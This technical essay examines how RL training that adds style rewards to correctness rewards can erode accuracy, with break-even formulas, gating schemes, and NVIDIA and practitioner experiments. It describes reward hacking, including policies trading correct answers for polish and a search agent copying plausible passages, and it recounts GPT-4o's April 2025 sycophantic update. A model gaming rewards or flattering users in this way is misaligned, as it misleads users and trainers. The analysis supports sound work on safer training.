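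Style also sways LLM judges, though how much this matters depends on how their scores are used. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) had judges rank 600 ideas in a plain version and in several restyled ones. Restyling changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty. Changing only the framing produced a rank shift of 1.9, changing the substance or logic produced a shift of 2.9, and combining weaker substance with persuasive presentation produced a shift of 3.7. Substance counted for more than style, but GRPO compares answers to the same prompt that may differ only slightly, so even a small effect of style can decide their order.

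### Causal decomposition and other repairs

Most repairs identify a particular bias and suppress it, but Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the legitimate signal. They treat an answer as the product of the intention behind the prompt and artefacts unrelated to the prompt, such as padding or flattery. If an answer mostly serves the intention, it should be possible to infer the question from it.

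One method trains a decoder to reconstruct the representation of the prompt from a sparse numerical representation of the answer. The training set has 20,000 prompts with four answers each, mostly from different models. The four answers share an intention but differ in style, so the features that help the decoder should be the shared ones. The reconstruction error serves as a score, and a lower error means the answer is closer to the prompt. When this score is used to train a reward model, the learned reward equals the ordinary reward minus a constant times the error.

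To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 good answers, making half longer and half more sycophantic while preserving the facts. The decoder gave the original the better score in 87.7% of cases. Given a preferred and a rejected answer, it gave the preferred one the better score 48.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the score adds something human preferences don't contain. The results also mean that the decoder is nearly useless for scoring correctness but fairly promising for detecting padding and flattery. They warn that it may reward answers that are on topic but false.

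The full reward model improved overall, but not in every category. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the 9-billion-parameter version rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Reasoning gained seven points, while safety and the easier chat questions each lost about one and a half. Safety fell because the decoder treats a refusal as off topic. An earlier method that trains on artificially altered pairs reached 85.9% at the same size, and at 2 billion parameters it scored higher, 75.5% against 74.5%.

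The effect on style is clearer in the matched rewrites, where Lu and colleagues compared lengthened and shortened versions of the same answers to helpfulness questions. The ordinary reward model scored one length higher about three times in four, while the new one did so 48% of the time, close to an even split. When both answers were long but only one stayed on topic, the ordinary model scored the on-topic answer higher 50% of the time and the new one 64%.

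The approach may not carry over to register, because the theory assumes that artefacts are independent of the prompt. Generic flattery is independent of it, but the right register depends heavily on what the user asked. A decoder might well count gentleness in a reply about a funeral as part of the prompt's intention. That is sensible for judging overall quality, but it doesn't help someone who wants to score tone in a separate reward term.

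Another approach reweights the training pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimate how each preference pair affects the reward model's losses on *RM-Bench*. They then retrain the model with weights chosen to improve performance on the hard condition, where the wrong answer has the richer style, and worsen it on the easy one. The first two rows of the table show the model before and after retraining. The third row shows a finer version that sets separate targets for subjects such as chat and code.

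| Training weights | Right answer has richer style | Styles match | Wrong answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Reweighted by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

The gap between the outer columns directly measures how much style affects the reward model's verdicts, and reweighting cuts it from 45 points to 17. The middle column, where style can't help or hurt, hardly changes. So the reward model became less sensitive to presentation without getting better at recognising right answers. The finer version leaves a larger gap and lowers the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler one.

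Correcting for length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise right answer (171 words on average) or a verbose right answer (477 words). An older model favoured verbose answers, as expected. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated their data against length bias, gave lower scores to the verbose right answers, so a concise wrong answer could outscore a long right one.

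The paper's own remedy changes the reward model's internal representations of answers. It subtracts the average representation of concise answers from that of verbose ones and treats the difference as a direction for length. Removing each representation's component along that direction narrowed the gaps in both kinds of model. The same technique reduced the biases against hedging and towards certain answer positions.

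Reward models often favor agreement with the user over correctness. On questions where the model ranked the right answer first without a user's suggestion, it favored a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing a direction for agreement failed to fix this, because it also reduced the model's preference for correct suggestions or brought other trade-offs. This makes sense because agreement is partly a matter of tone and partly a claim about who is right, and rewording can't separate the two.

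### Style control by regression

Leaderboards have a similar problem to reward models. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for one of two anonymous answers, and a model can win votes through length and layout. *RM-Bench* took its style features, length and Markdown, from the style correction that Chatbot Arena introduced in 2024.

Without the correction, the leaderboard uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model, with a strength β_m for each language model m in place of a score for each answer. Style control adds variables for the difference in style between the two answers:

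$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad t = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k$$

Each z measures how much more of a feature, such as tokens, headings, lists or bold text, A's answer has than B's. The fit estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. If z₁ is the difference in length in standard deviations and γ₁ is 0.25, t rises by 0.5 when A's answer is two standard deviations longer. If the models are equally strong, that raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. Ranking the models by β alone estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same style.

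The coefficients don't establish what caused the votes. Suppose model A's answers are always two standard deviations longer than model B's, and A wins 62% of the time. A strength gap of 0.5 with no length effect fits those votes as well as a strength gap of zero with a length coefficient of 0.25. Only votes where the length difference varies can separate the two explanations. Even then, if a model writes longer answers when it has more to say, the length coefficient will absorb some of the effect of quality, and the correction will penalise useful detail. The regression also corrects only for the features it includes, so if warmth wins votes and no variable measures it, its effect stays in β.

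A developer could subtract the fitted style effects from a reward. *ODIN* tested a similar method, a penalty equal to a constant times length. It helped, but less than the two-output model did. *ODIN* also notes that the relation between reward and length keeps shifting as the policy changes. A coefficient fitted before training may therefore be wrong halfway through.

GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. A correction fitted to data from many prompts can remove the overall correlation between reward and length but leave one among those answers. *One Bias After Another* measured the correlation within prompts, using 64 candidate answers to each. Removing the length direction lowered the average size of this correlation across five reward models from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than a correction fitted across all prompts.

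### Hedges, padding and stated confidence

A reasonable way to tell whether a hedge is content or style is to delete it and ask whether a reader would now be misled. If the policy replaces "Sources disagree on whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932" with 1932 alone, the reader will wrongly think the date is settled. "It's worth bearing in mind that circumstances may vary" can usually be deleted without anyone noticing. Hedges whose removal would mislead the reader belong in the correctness term, C, and only the others belong in the style term, S.

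A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1932" is harder to classify as style or content, because its accuracy depends on how often the policy gets such questions right. The hedge is accurate if the policy is right half the time, but padding if it's right 99% of the time. A judge can't determine this from a single answer. A GRPO group gives a rough indication, since hedging is reasonable when three of eight rollouts are correct.

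Reward models mostly penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. Accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain regardless of how likely its answers are to be correct.

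Removing the direction for hedging reduced the bias and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. The reward models' preferences also became more sensible, as they favoured the direct version when they could rank the answers correctly without any hedges and the hedged version when they couldn't.

Removal had a less predictable effect on stated confidence. The paper appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and the answer's correctness. The highest correlation among the five unmodified models was 0.35. For one Qwen-based model, removing the confidence directions at the standard strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing them at 1.5 times that strength lowered it to 0.01. For a Llama-based model, the standard strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. The same directions apparently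 hold both the bias and real information about confidence, so a developer would have to tune the removal for each reward model.

Rubrics can have this bias written into them. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI describes a judge that scores open-ended answers against rubrics. These include rules that discourage opening praise, disclaimers and self-qualification, and reward clear, decisive answers. Moonshot AI acknowledges that this may favour confident and assertive responses even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. The rules probably remove a lot of padding, but a ban on phrases such as "I might be wrong" also removes them when they are true.

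A better arrangement is to score confidence against results. RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is a method that Damani, Puri and colleagues published in 2025. The policy gives an answer and a number q between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer with q = 0.6 earns 0.84, and a wrong one with q = 0.6 earns −0.36. If the wrong answer comes with full confidence, it earns −1. For a policy that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

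$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

and its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best choice is q = p. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40 and stating 0.5 earns 0.45. At the best choice the expected reward equals p², which rises with accuracy, so the policy can't gain by giving worse answers that are easier to be sure about.

Scoring confidence this way lets S penalise empty hedges without pushing the policy to overclaim. But verifier errors distort q. If the policy is always right but the verifier rejects 10% of right answers because of their wording, the best value of q is 0.9, and the policy learns to understate its confidence. The reward also covers only the number, so a reply can state 0.6 in the field and "definitely" in the prose unless the developer also scores whether the two agree.

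## What happens when the two scores are added with weights

The usual way to combine the two scores is to multiply the style score by a weight, w, and add it to the correctness score:

$$R = C + wS$$

The correctness score C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the style score S runs from 0 to 1. We assume for now that both scorers are perfect, so wording never affects C and facts never affect S.

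With w = 0.3, right answers score between 1 and 1.3, and wrong answers score between 0 and 0.3. Any weight below 1 keeps the two ranges apart, so every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, regardless of style. For the leap-year question, "No." would score 1 and the polished wrong answer 0.3, whereas the single blended score ranked them in the opposite order. With several style terms, the weights have to add up to less than 1, because four terms at 0.3 each, for example, would let a wrong answer score 1.2.

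A style weight below 1 keeps every right answer ranked above every wrong one, but training can still lower accuracy. Training changes habits that carry over from prompt to prompt, and a habit can gain more reward from style than it loses from correctness.

### The break-even point

If p is the policy's accuracy and s̄ is its average style score, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p + w\bar{s}$$

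If correctness has weight 1 and style has weight w, a change that raises average style by s and lowers accuracy by d changes the average reward by ws − d. The average reward rises whenever ws is larger than d.

Suppose S measures directness, w is 0.3, and the policy starts with an accuracy of 0.80 and an average style score of 0.4. Its average reward is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.92. It could raise its style score to 0.9 by giving its answer in the first sentence instead of working the problem out first. Style would then contribute 0.27, so accuracy could fall by 15 percentage points, to 0.65, without lowering the average reward. If accuracy fell by only 10 points, the average reward would rise by 0.05.

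Over 100 prompts, the new habit adds 0.15 per prompt, or 15 in total, and turning 15 right answers into wrong ones subtracts 15. On each of those 15 prompts, the old answer would still have scored higher than the new one, as the ranking rule requires.

The formula also limits how much accuracy a policy can lose without lowering its total reward. Style can't rise above 1, so the limit is w(1 − s̄), where s̄ is the policy's starting style score. In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. A developer willing to lose at most 2 points would need a weight of about 0.03, which may be too small to teach much style. The limit applies to average accuracy over the training prompts, so the losses could still fall entirely on the hardest ones.

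Adding the scores doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. A policy that stays at 0.80 on accuracy and also reaches 0.9 on style earns 1.07, more than any of the trades described above. Accuracy is at risk when the two goals compete, or when the policy learns to improve style well before it learns to do so without losing accuracy.

### Compromises that no weight selects

A developer might hope to find the right balance by trying different weights. Some balances are out of reach, however, even when nothing available is better on both counts. Suppose training could produce three policies, with these invented scores:

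| Policy | Accuracy | Style | Reward at w = 0.1 | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Middle | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Polished | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The middle policy is more accurate than the polished one and has better style than the plain one, so a developer could reasonably want it. But it scores higher than the plain policy only when w is above 0.3, and higher than the polished one only when w is below about 0.13. No weight meets both conditions, so the highest-scoring policy switches directly from plain to polished as w passes 0.2.

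On a graph of accuracy against style, each weight sets the slope of a straight line, and the best policy for that weight is the first one the line touches as it moves in from the top right. The middle policy lies below the straight line joining the other two, so the moving line touches one of them first whatever the weight.

A model that wrote like the polished policy on 40% of prompts and like the plain one on the rest would average 0.76 accuracy and a style score of 0.6, so it would score better than the middle policy. Users might still prefer consistent, moderately friendly answers to ones that alternate between curt and effusive. At w = 0.2, every such mixture earns the same reward, so the weighted sum provides no basis for choosing among them. A developer who wants the middle policy needs another rule, such as maximizing the style score while keeping accuracy at or above 0.74.

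### Why the policy learns the easier term first

GRPO compares rewards within a group of rollouts, so a reward term affects learning only when the rollouts differ on it. Suppose that early in training, each rollout on a hard problem has a 5% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of meeting a style target. A group of eight rollouts then has about a 34% chance of containing both right and wrong answers, and about a 98% chance of containing both rollouts that meet the style target and rollouts that miss it. Far more groups therefore provide a training signal for style than for correctness.

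In the other two thirds, the weight has no effect either. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the reward is just wS, and the weight cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{wS_i - w\,\mathrm{mean}(S)}{w\,\mathrm{std}(S)} = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

When the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, a style weight w of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1, apart from the effect of the small constant that some implementations add to the denominator. Lowering w reduces the influence of style only in groups with mixed results.

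Style habits probably also transfer to new prompts more easily than problem-solving steps do. A policy that learns to state its conclusion first can do so on any prompt, but the step that corrected its solution to one geometry problem may not help with the next.

A related bias favours easier questions. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, including GRPO, implicitly weights questions by the model's accuracy on them. The gradient of a success probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so for the same proportional improvement, a question the model solves 90% of the time contributes a gradient nine times as large as one it solves 10% of the time. A style target that the policy already meets fairly often has the same kind of advantage, although the paper's result concerns questions,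 not reward terms.

Training curves from the *GDPO* paper show this pattern. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics with two equally weighted rewards. One was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 if the response stayed within 4,000 tokens. The length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 steps, while the correctness reward dropped. The correctness reward then recovered, but under ordinary GRPO it started falling again after about 400 steps.

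### NVIDIA's weight sweep

Liu and colleagues tested whether reducing the weight on length would make correctness the priority again. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight at 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and sampled 16 answers to each test question. The table shows their results with ordinary GRPO, in percent. The averages cover five mathematics tests, including AIME, a hard American competition.

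| Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| 1.0 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 67.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 68.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 68.8 | 2.1 |

Halving the weight on the length score barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Only cutting it to 0.25 made a visible difference, and even then 4.9% of answers on AIME exceeded the limit, compared with 85.6% before training. The results were similar when the researchers normalised each score separately. They conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one goal is much easier than the other.

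AIME accuracy rose with each cut, by 3.1 points in total. The 2024 competition used for the test has only 30 problems, and one point is about five of the 480 answers. The consistent rise suggests a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

The break-even rule offers another reason for the weak response. At a weight of 1, training raised the share of AIME answers within the limit by 83.5 points and lowered accuracy by 5.2. That trade increases the total reward at any weight above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06, and the smallest weight in the sweep was four times as large. The estimate is rough because the model trained on other problems. Training also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000, so some very long answers that count as correct on the test would have earned no reward in training. The true break-even weight may therefore be even lower.

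The average hides differences between the tests. With equal weights and ordinary GRPO, AIME accuracy fell in all three models, from 29.8% to 23.1%, from 55.4% to 50.2%, and from 63.7% to 54.6%. On three of the other four tests, accuracy rose in every model. The length limit seems to have hurt accuracy most on the problems that needed the longest reasoning.

The accuracy figures may not apply to tone, partly because the length limit covered the whole response, including the reasoning. Meeting that limit directly removed working that a hard problem might need, whereas a warmth score applied only to the final reply would not constrain the reasoning. The finding that changing the weight had little effect is more likely to apply to tone, because it resulted from one term being easier to satisfy than the other, and sounding friendly is usually easier than solving the problem.

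### A search agent with five terms

Verma, a practitioner, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and recorded how a reward that summed five terms went wrong. The correctness term was F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. A second term rewarded grounding, measured by whether the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three were penalties for the number of tool calls, repeated queries, and malformed calls. The four terms besides F1 concern the agent's behaviour rather than its tone, but like a style term, they don't depend on whether the answer is right.

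The agent's average exact-match score on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to about 19.9% at step 1,000, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50. Grounding was about 88%, and the agent made about one query per question. These figures would be consistent with an agent that searches once and copies something plausible from the results. That strategy would avoid the penalties and earn the grounding reward even if the passage didn't answer the question.

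The run collapsed at about step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so he blames the structure of the reward. He thought changing the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, so he switched to a gate that scales the extra terms in proportion to correctness.

This is one run, and its measurements are unreliable. Verma reports that two evaluations of his best checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he hasn't reconciled them. That gap is wider than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, so a change in evaluation conditions could account for some of the fall. His claim about weights also goes a little too far. If every extra term has a limited range, small enough weights do limit how much accuracy the policy can give up in exchange for a higher total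 reward. But these limits add up across terms, so with four extra terms the total can easily exceed what a developer intended.

### Rewards for staying in one language

Language rewards address a drift in reasoning language that correctness rewards can make worse. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that during GRPO training, a model's reasoning drifts back to the language that dominated its pre-training, and that performance in languages with little training data suffers badly. So style still changes when the style weight w is 0, because the policy moves towards whatever style earns the most correctness reward.

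*DeepSeek-R1* tests its language reward by comparing a 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without that one term. Without the term, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The model trained with it kept a stable level of language consistency, with comparable mathematics results and slightly worse coding results.

The more recent *ReasonXL* experiments weighted accuracy at 1.0, language at 0.2, format at 0.1, and a repetition penalty at 0.3. By the break-even rule, a language weight of 0.2 could offset a loss of up to 20 points of accuracy if the policy started with no text in the target language. But supervised fine-tuning had already brought the share of reasoning in that language to between 72.5% and 96.5%. With at most 27.5% left to convert, the language reward could offset a loss of only about 5 points.

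Gurgurov and colleagues found that overall accuracy rose during reinforcement learning for all eight combinations of model and language. In Italian, the smaller model rose from 64.6% to 70.2%, above the 64.9% it originally scored when reasoning in English. In French, the larger model rose from 45.4% to 58.7% but remained below its original 67.9%. The shortfalls in French and Spanish therefore arose in the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning with a combined reward for language and accuracy later recovered part of the loss.

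One result does look like a trade-off between accuracy and language. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's Spanish science score fell from 56.0% to 54.1%, while the share of its reasoning in Spanish rose from 78.3% to 100%. But the larger model's science score went up, even though its share of Spanish reasoning had further to rise. The safest reading is that a modest language weight need not reduce accuracy much if the policy already writes mostly in the right language when reinforcement learning starts.

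A language reward may also affect some prompts more than others. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in eight languages at four levels of difficulty. The model stayed consistent in English and Chinese, but its consistency broke down in languages such as Arabic, French and Swahili. Where consistency fails mainly on hard problems, a model can gain the most language reward on prompts where its accuracy is already low. On those prompts, all the rollouts in a group are likely to be wrong, and lowering the language reward's weight then makes no difference.

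### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI's first public account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

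OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

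Adding a new term can change which reply scores higher, even if the weight on the old term stays the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if the developer adds approval with a weight of 0.3, its total is 0.75 and the flattering reply's is 0.77. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights or said how it combined the signals.

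The episode is limited evidence about style terms because user approval doesn't depend on style alone. Users may press thumbs-down because an answer was wrong, and OpenAI notes that the signal is often useful for that reason. They may also press thumbs-up because the model endorsed a bad plan, which is a fault of content. The added signal therefore agreed with correctness in some cases and worked against it in others, and it is hard to say how much of the harm came from rewarding a pleasant manner.

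OpenAI missed the problem in its checks before launch. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the user data. The measures in the user trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model against the same kind of signal that had helped train it.

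### What to log

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a plot in which the training reward rises while performance falls on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. Logging C and S separately for every rollout adds little overhead and would show whether a rise in reward came from better answers. Verma also recommends saving the response text, flags for truncation and parsing errors, and the reward code version, so that a developer can rescore old rollouts after fixing a scorer. When this takes too much storage, he keeps full logs for evaluations and a sample for training.

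To see how much each term influences the updates, the developer should compare the standard deviations of C and wS within each group, since the averages don't show this. If half of a group's rollouts are right, C has a standard deviation of 0.5. If S has a standard deviation of 0.2 and w is 0.3, wS has a standard deviation of only 0.06. It also helps to log the share of groups in which all the rollouts are right or all are wrong, because the weight has no effect in those groups.

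Accuracy needs to be measured separately on questions outside the training set, with a checker that training doesn't use, because C reflects any errors in the verifier. Results should be split by difficulty, or a stable average can hide a loss like the one on AIME. The test set also has to be large enough, since by Verma's calculation an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500, and 3.1 with 1,000. Style needs a held-out check as well, preferably with a different judge, to catch a policy that has learned to raise the training judge's scores without improving its style.

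To choose a style weight, the developer can train at several values, including 0, and plot held-out accuracy against held-out style. The run at 0 shows how correctness training alone affects style. The plot shows whether small weights improve style without reducing accuracy. If neighbouring weights give very different policies, there may be compromises between those policies that the developer can't reach by adjusting the weight.

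Making such a plot precise takes many runs, because two runs with the same settings can end up with different accuracies. Verma estimates the standard deviation between his own runs at about 5 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two weights takes about 16 runs at each weight, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. Few developers can do that many runs, but a handful should be enough to reveal a loss as large as the 15 points in the break-even example.

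## Making style count only when the answer is right

A plain weighted sum rewards style on every answer, so a policy can raise its score by writing its wrong answers more nicely. A gate closes off that route by making the style reward depend on correctness. The simplest version is a hard gate, which multiplies the two:

$$R = C(1 + wS)$$

A wrong answer has C = 0, so it scores 0 regardless of style, while a right answer scores between 1 and 1 + w. On the leap-year question with w = 0.3, "No." scores 1, the polished right answer scores 1.3, and both wrong answers score 0. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one at any positive weight, whereas the plain sum guarantees this only for weights below 1.

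### Gates for partial credit

If the correctness score can fall between 0 and 1, the developer has to decide how right is right enough. A threshold gate adds the style term only when correctness reaches a set level t:

$$R = \begin{cases} C + wS & \text{if } C \ge t \\ C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate of this kind to train a small model that passes questions to larger ones. The answer's F1 score must exceed a threshold before the small model earns any reward for format, for making few calls to other models, or for spreading the calls among them.

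Verma uses a smooth gate for his search agent. If F is the F1 score and A is the weighted total of the other four terms, the reward is

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,A, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

The factor multiplying A has no learned parameters. It is 0 when F is 0, 0.311 when F is 0.5, and 0.731 when F is 1, so even a perfect answer gets only 73% of A.

Verma argues that a hard gate makes the reward jagged and the updates unstable near the boundary, while a smooth one keeps the reward differentiable. The point about differentiability is mistaken, because policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward. The gradient of the expected reward is

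$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y. R is just a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, and in GRPO the advantage takes its place. F1 comes from counting words in a finished text, so it has no derivative with respect to the model's parameters in the first place. The expected reward also changes smoothly as the probabilities change, even if R itself jumps from 0 to 1.

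When correctness is either 0 or 1, Verma's gate takes only the values 0 and 0.731, so it is a hard gate with a slightly smaller weight.

His other argument, that a smooth gate gives a graded signal, is stronger. Suppose two rollouts both have an F1 of 0.4, but one is based on a retrieved passage and the other is a guess. A threshold at 0.5 gives them the same reward. The smooth gate gives the first one about 24% of the grounding points it would earn in a plain sum. A threshold also lets a single word switch the whole style term on or off, which adds noise. These benefits come from partial credit, and multiplying A by F alone would provide them too.

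But partial credit can favor a wrong answer over a right one if the score measures correctness poorly. Suppose the reference answer is "Battle of Hastings". The answer "Hastings" is right but matches only one of the three words, so its F1 is 0.5. "Battle of Bosworth" is wrong but matches two of the three, so its F1 is 0.67. Verma's gate passes 31% of the other reward terms to the right answer and 44% to the wrong one, and a threshold at 0.6 would pass them only to the wrong one. For questions with short, checkable answers, a yes-or-no correctness score with a hard gate seems safer. The smooth gate makes more sense when the score measures partial success, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

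### The trade that remains

A gate makes it less profitable to give up accuracy for style, but it doesn't make it unprofitable. If style is independent of correctness, the average reward under a hard gate is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p(1 + w\bar{s})$$

In the break-even example, the policy has an accuracy of 0.80, w = 0.3, and the average style score could rise from 0.4 to 0.9. Before the rise, each right answer is worth 1.12 on average, so the average reward is 0.80 × 1.12 = 0.896. After it, each right answer is worth 1.27, so the policy breaks even at an accuracy of 0.896/1.27 = 0.706. It can lose up to 9.4 percentage points of accuracy without lowering its reward, compared with 15 under the plain sum.

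Compared with the plain sum, the gate protects accuracy most on hard questions, where accuracy is low. In this example, a gated policy can lose about 12% of its right answers, whatever its accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.20, that is 2.4 percentage points. The plain sum would still allow a loss of 15 points, or three quarters of the right answers.

Only the style scores of right answers count toward the average here, since wrong answers get no reward. If the new habit gave every right answer a style score of 1, the permitted loss would be 11.1 points.

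The weight still matters even when every right answer beats every wrong one. With w = 5, the same change in style would offset a fall in accuracy from 80% to 44%. Large gated weights occur in practice. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) trains models to solve problems with images. Its reward gives 0.10 for format and 0.25 for a right answer. A right answer can earn up to 0.8625 more if its intermediate results match those of a verified solution and its last result agrees with its final answer. The gated part can therefore be 3.45 times as large as the reward for being right. With everything else fixed, a rise in the match from 0.4 to 0.9 would offset a fall in accuracy from 80% to 46%.

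Such a fall is unlikely in their setting, because getting the intermediate results right usually helps with the final answer. Warmth does not help with the final answer, so a developer who rewards it only when the answer is right should still keep its weight small.

### When style is a penalty

Developers often write style terms as penalties, for example for excess length or repeated apologies. With a penalty P between 0 and 1, the gated reward becomes

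$$R = C(1 - wP)$$

The penalty now applies only to right answers, so a wrong answer scores 0 whether it apologises once or nine times. Right answers always score higher than wrong ones only if wP stays below 1 or, with several penalties, if their weighted total does. In Verma's reward, three of the four gated terms are penalties and the fourth is a grounding reward. The gate multiplies all four by 0.731 for a perfect answer, so that answer scores lower than a completely wrong one if the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37.

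The penalty form also allows a larger loss of accuracy. If P falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the same change in style as before, the average reward starts at 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.656 and the policy breaks even at an accuracy of 0.656/0.97 = 0.676, a loss of 12.4 points instead of 9.4. Rewriting the penalty as a bonus for avoiding the fault, C(1 + w(1 − P)), reduces the loss to 9.4 points. The two forms give identical advantages in a group where every rollout is right, so the bonus form has no disadvantage there.

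Some faults are bad in any answer. For example, the developer presumably wants to discourage the policy from insulting users even when its answer is wrong, so the penalty for insults should not depend on correctness.

### Results with a gated length reward

The clearest published test again concerns length. In NVIDIA's experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the plain length reward with a conditioned one, which is 1 only if the response is both correct and within the length limit. Adding this to the correctness reward gives the hard gate above with w = 1. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and with their own GDPO, which normalizes each reward term using its own mean and spread within the group before adding the terms. The table shows results in percent, with averages over the same five mathematics tests as before.

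| Method and length reward | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, plain | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| GDPO, plain | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.3 | 4.9 |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, or about 22 more correct answers out of 480. The untrained model scored 55.4%. The gate also raised the share of answers that ran over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. For many purposes, the gain in accuracy would outweigh that increase.

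The gate worked poorly with ordinary GRPO. AIME accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but the average over the five tests didn't change, and 29.2% of AIME answers exceeded the length limit. In the earlier weight sweep, the ungated reward with its weight cut to 0.25 reached the same 53.3% on AIME with only 4.9% of answers over the limit. The gate's advantage in these experiments therefore depended on the update rule, and a developer using ordinary GRPO might do just as well with a small weight and no gate.

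The looser control of length is to be expected, because wrong answers aren't penalized for length and more than 40% of the AIME answers were wrong. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the long answers were wrong, but I expect a good share were.

The gate also made the effect of changing the length weight more predictable. Cutting the weight had erratic effects under the plain reward. Under the gated reward, each cut from 1.0 down to 0.25 led to somewhat more answers exceeding the length limit, for both training methods. Correctness also dipped only slightly early in training. One likely reason is that the gate removes the training signal from groups in which every rollout is wrong, where the weight has no effect under a plain sum.

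### Taking the gate away

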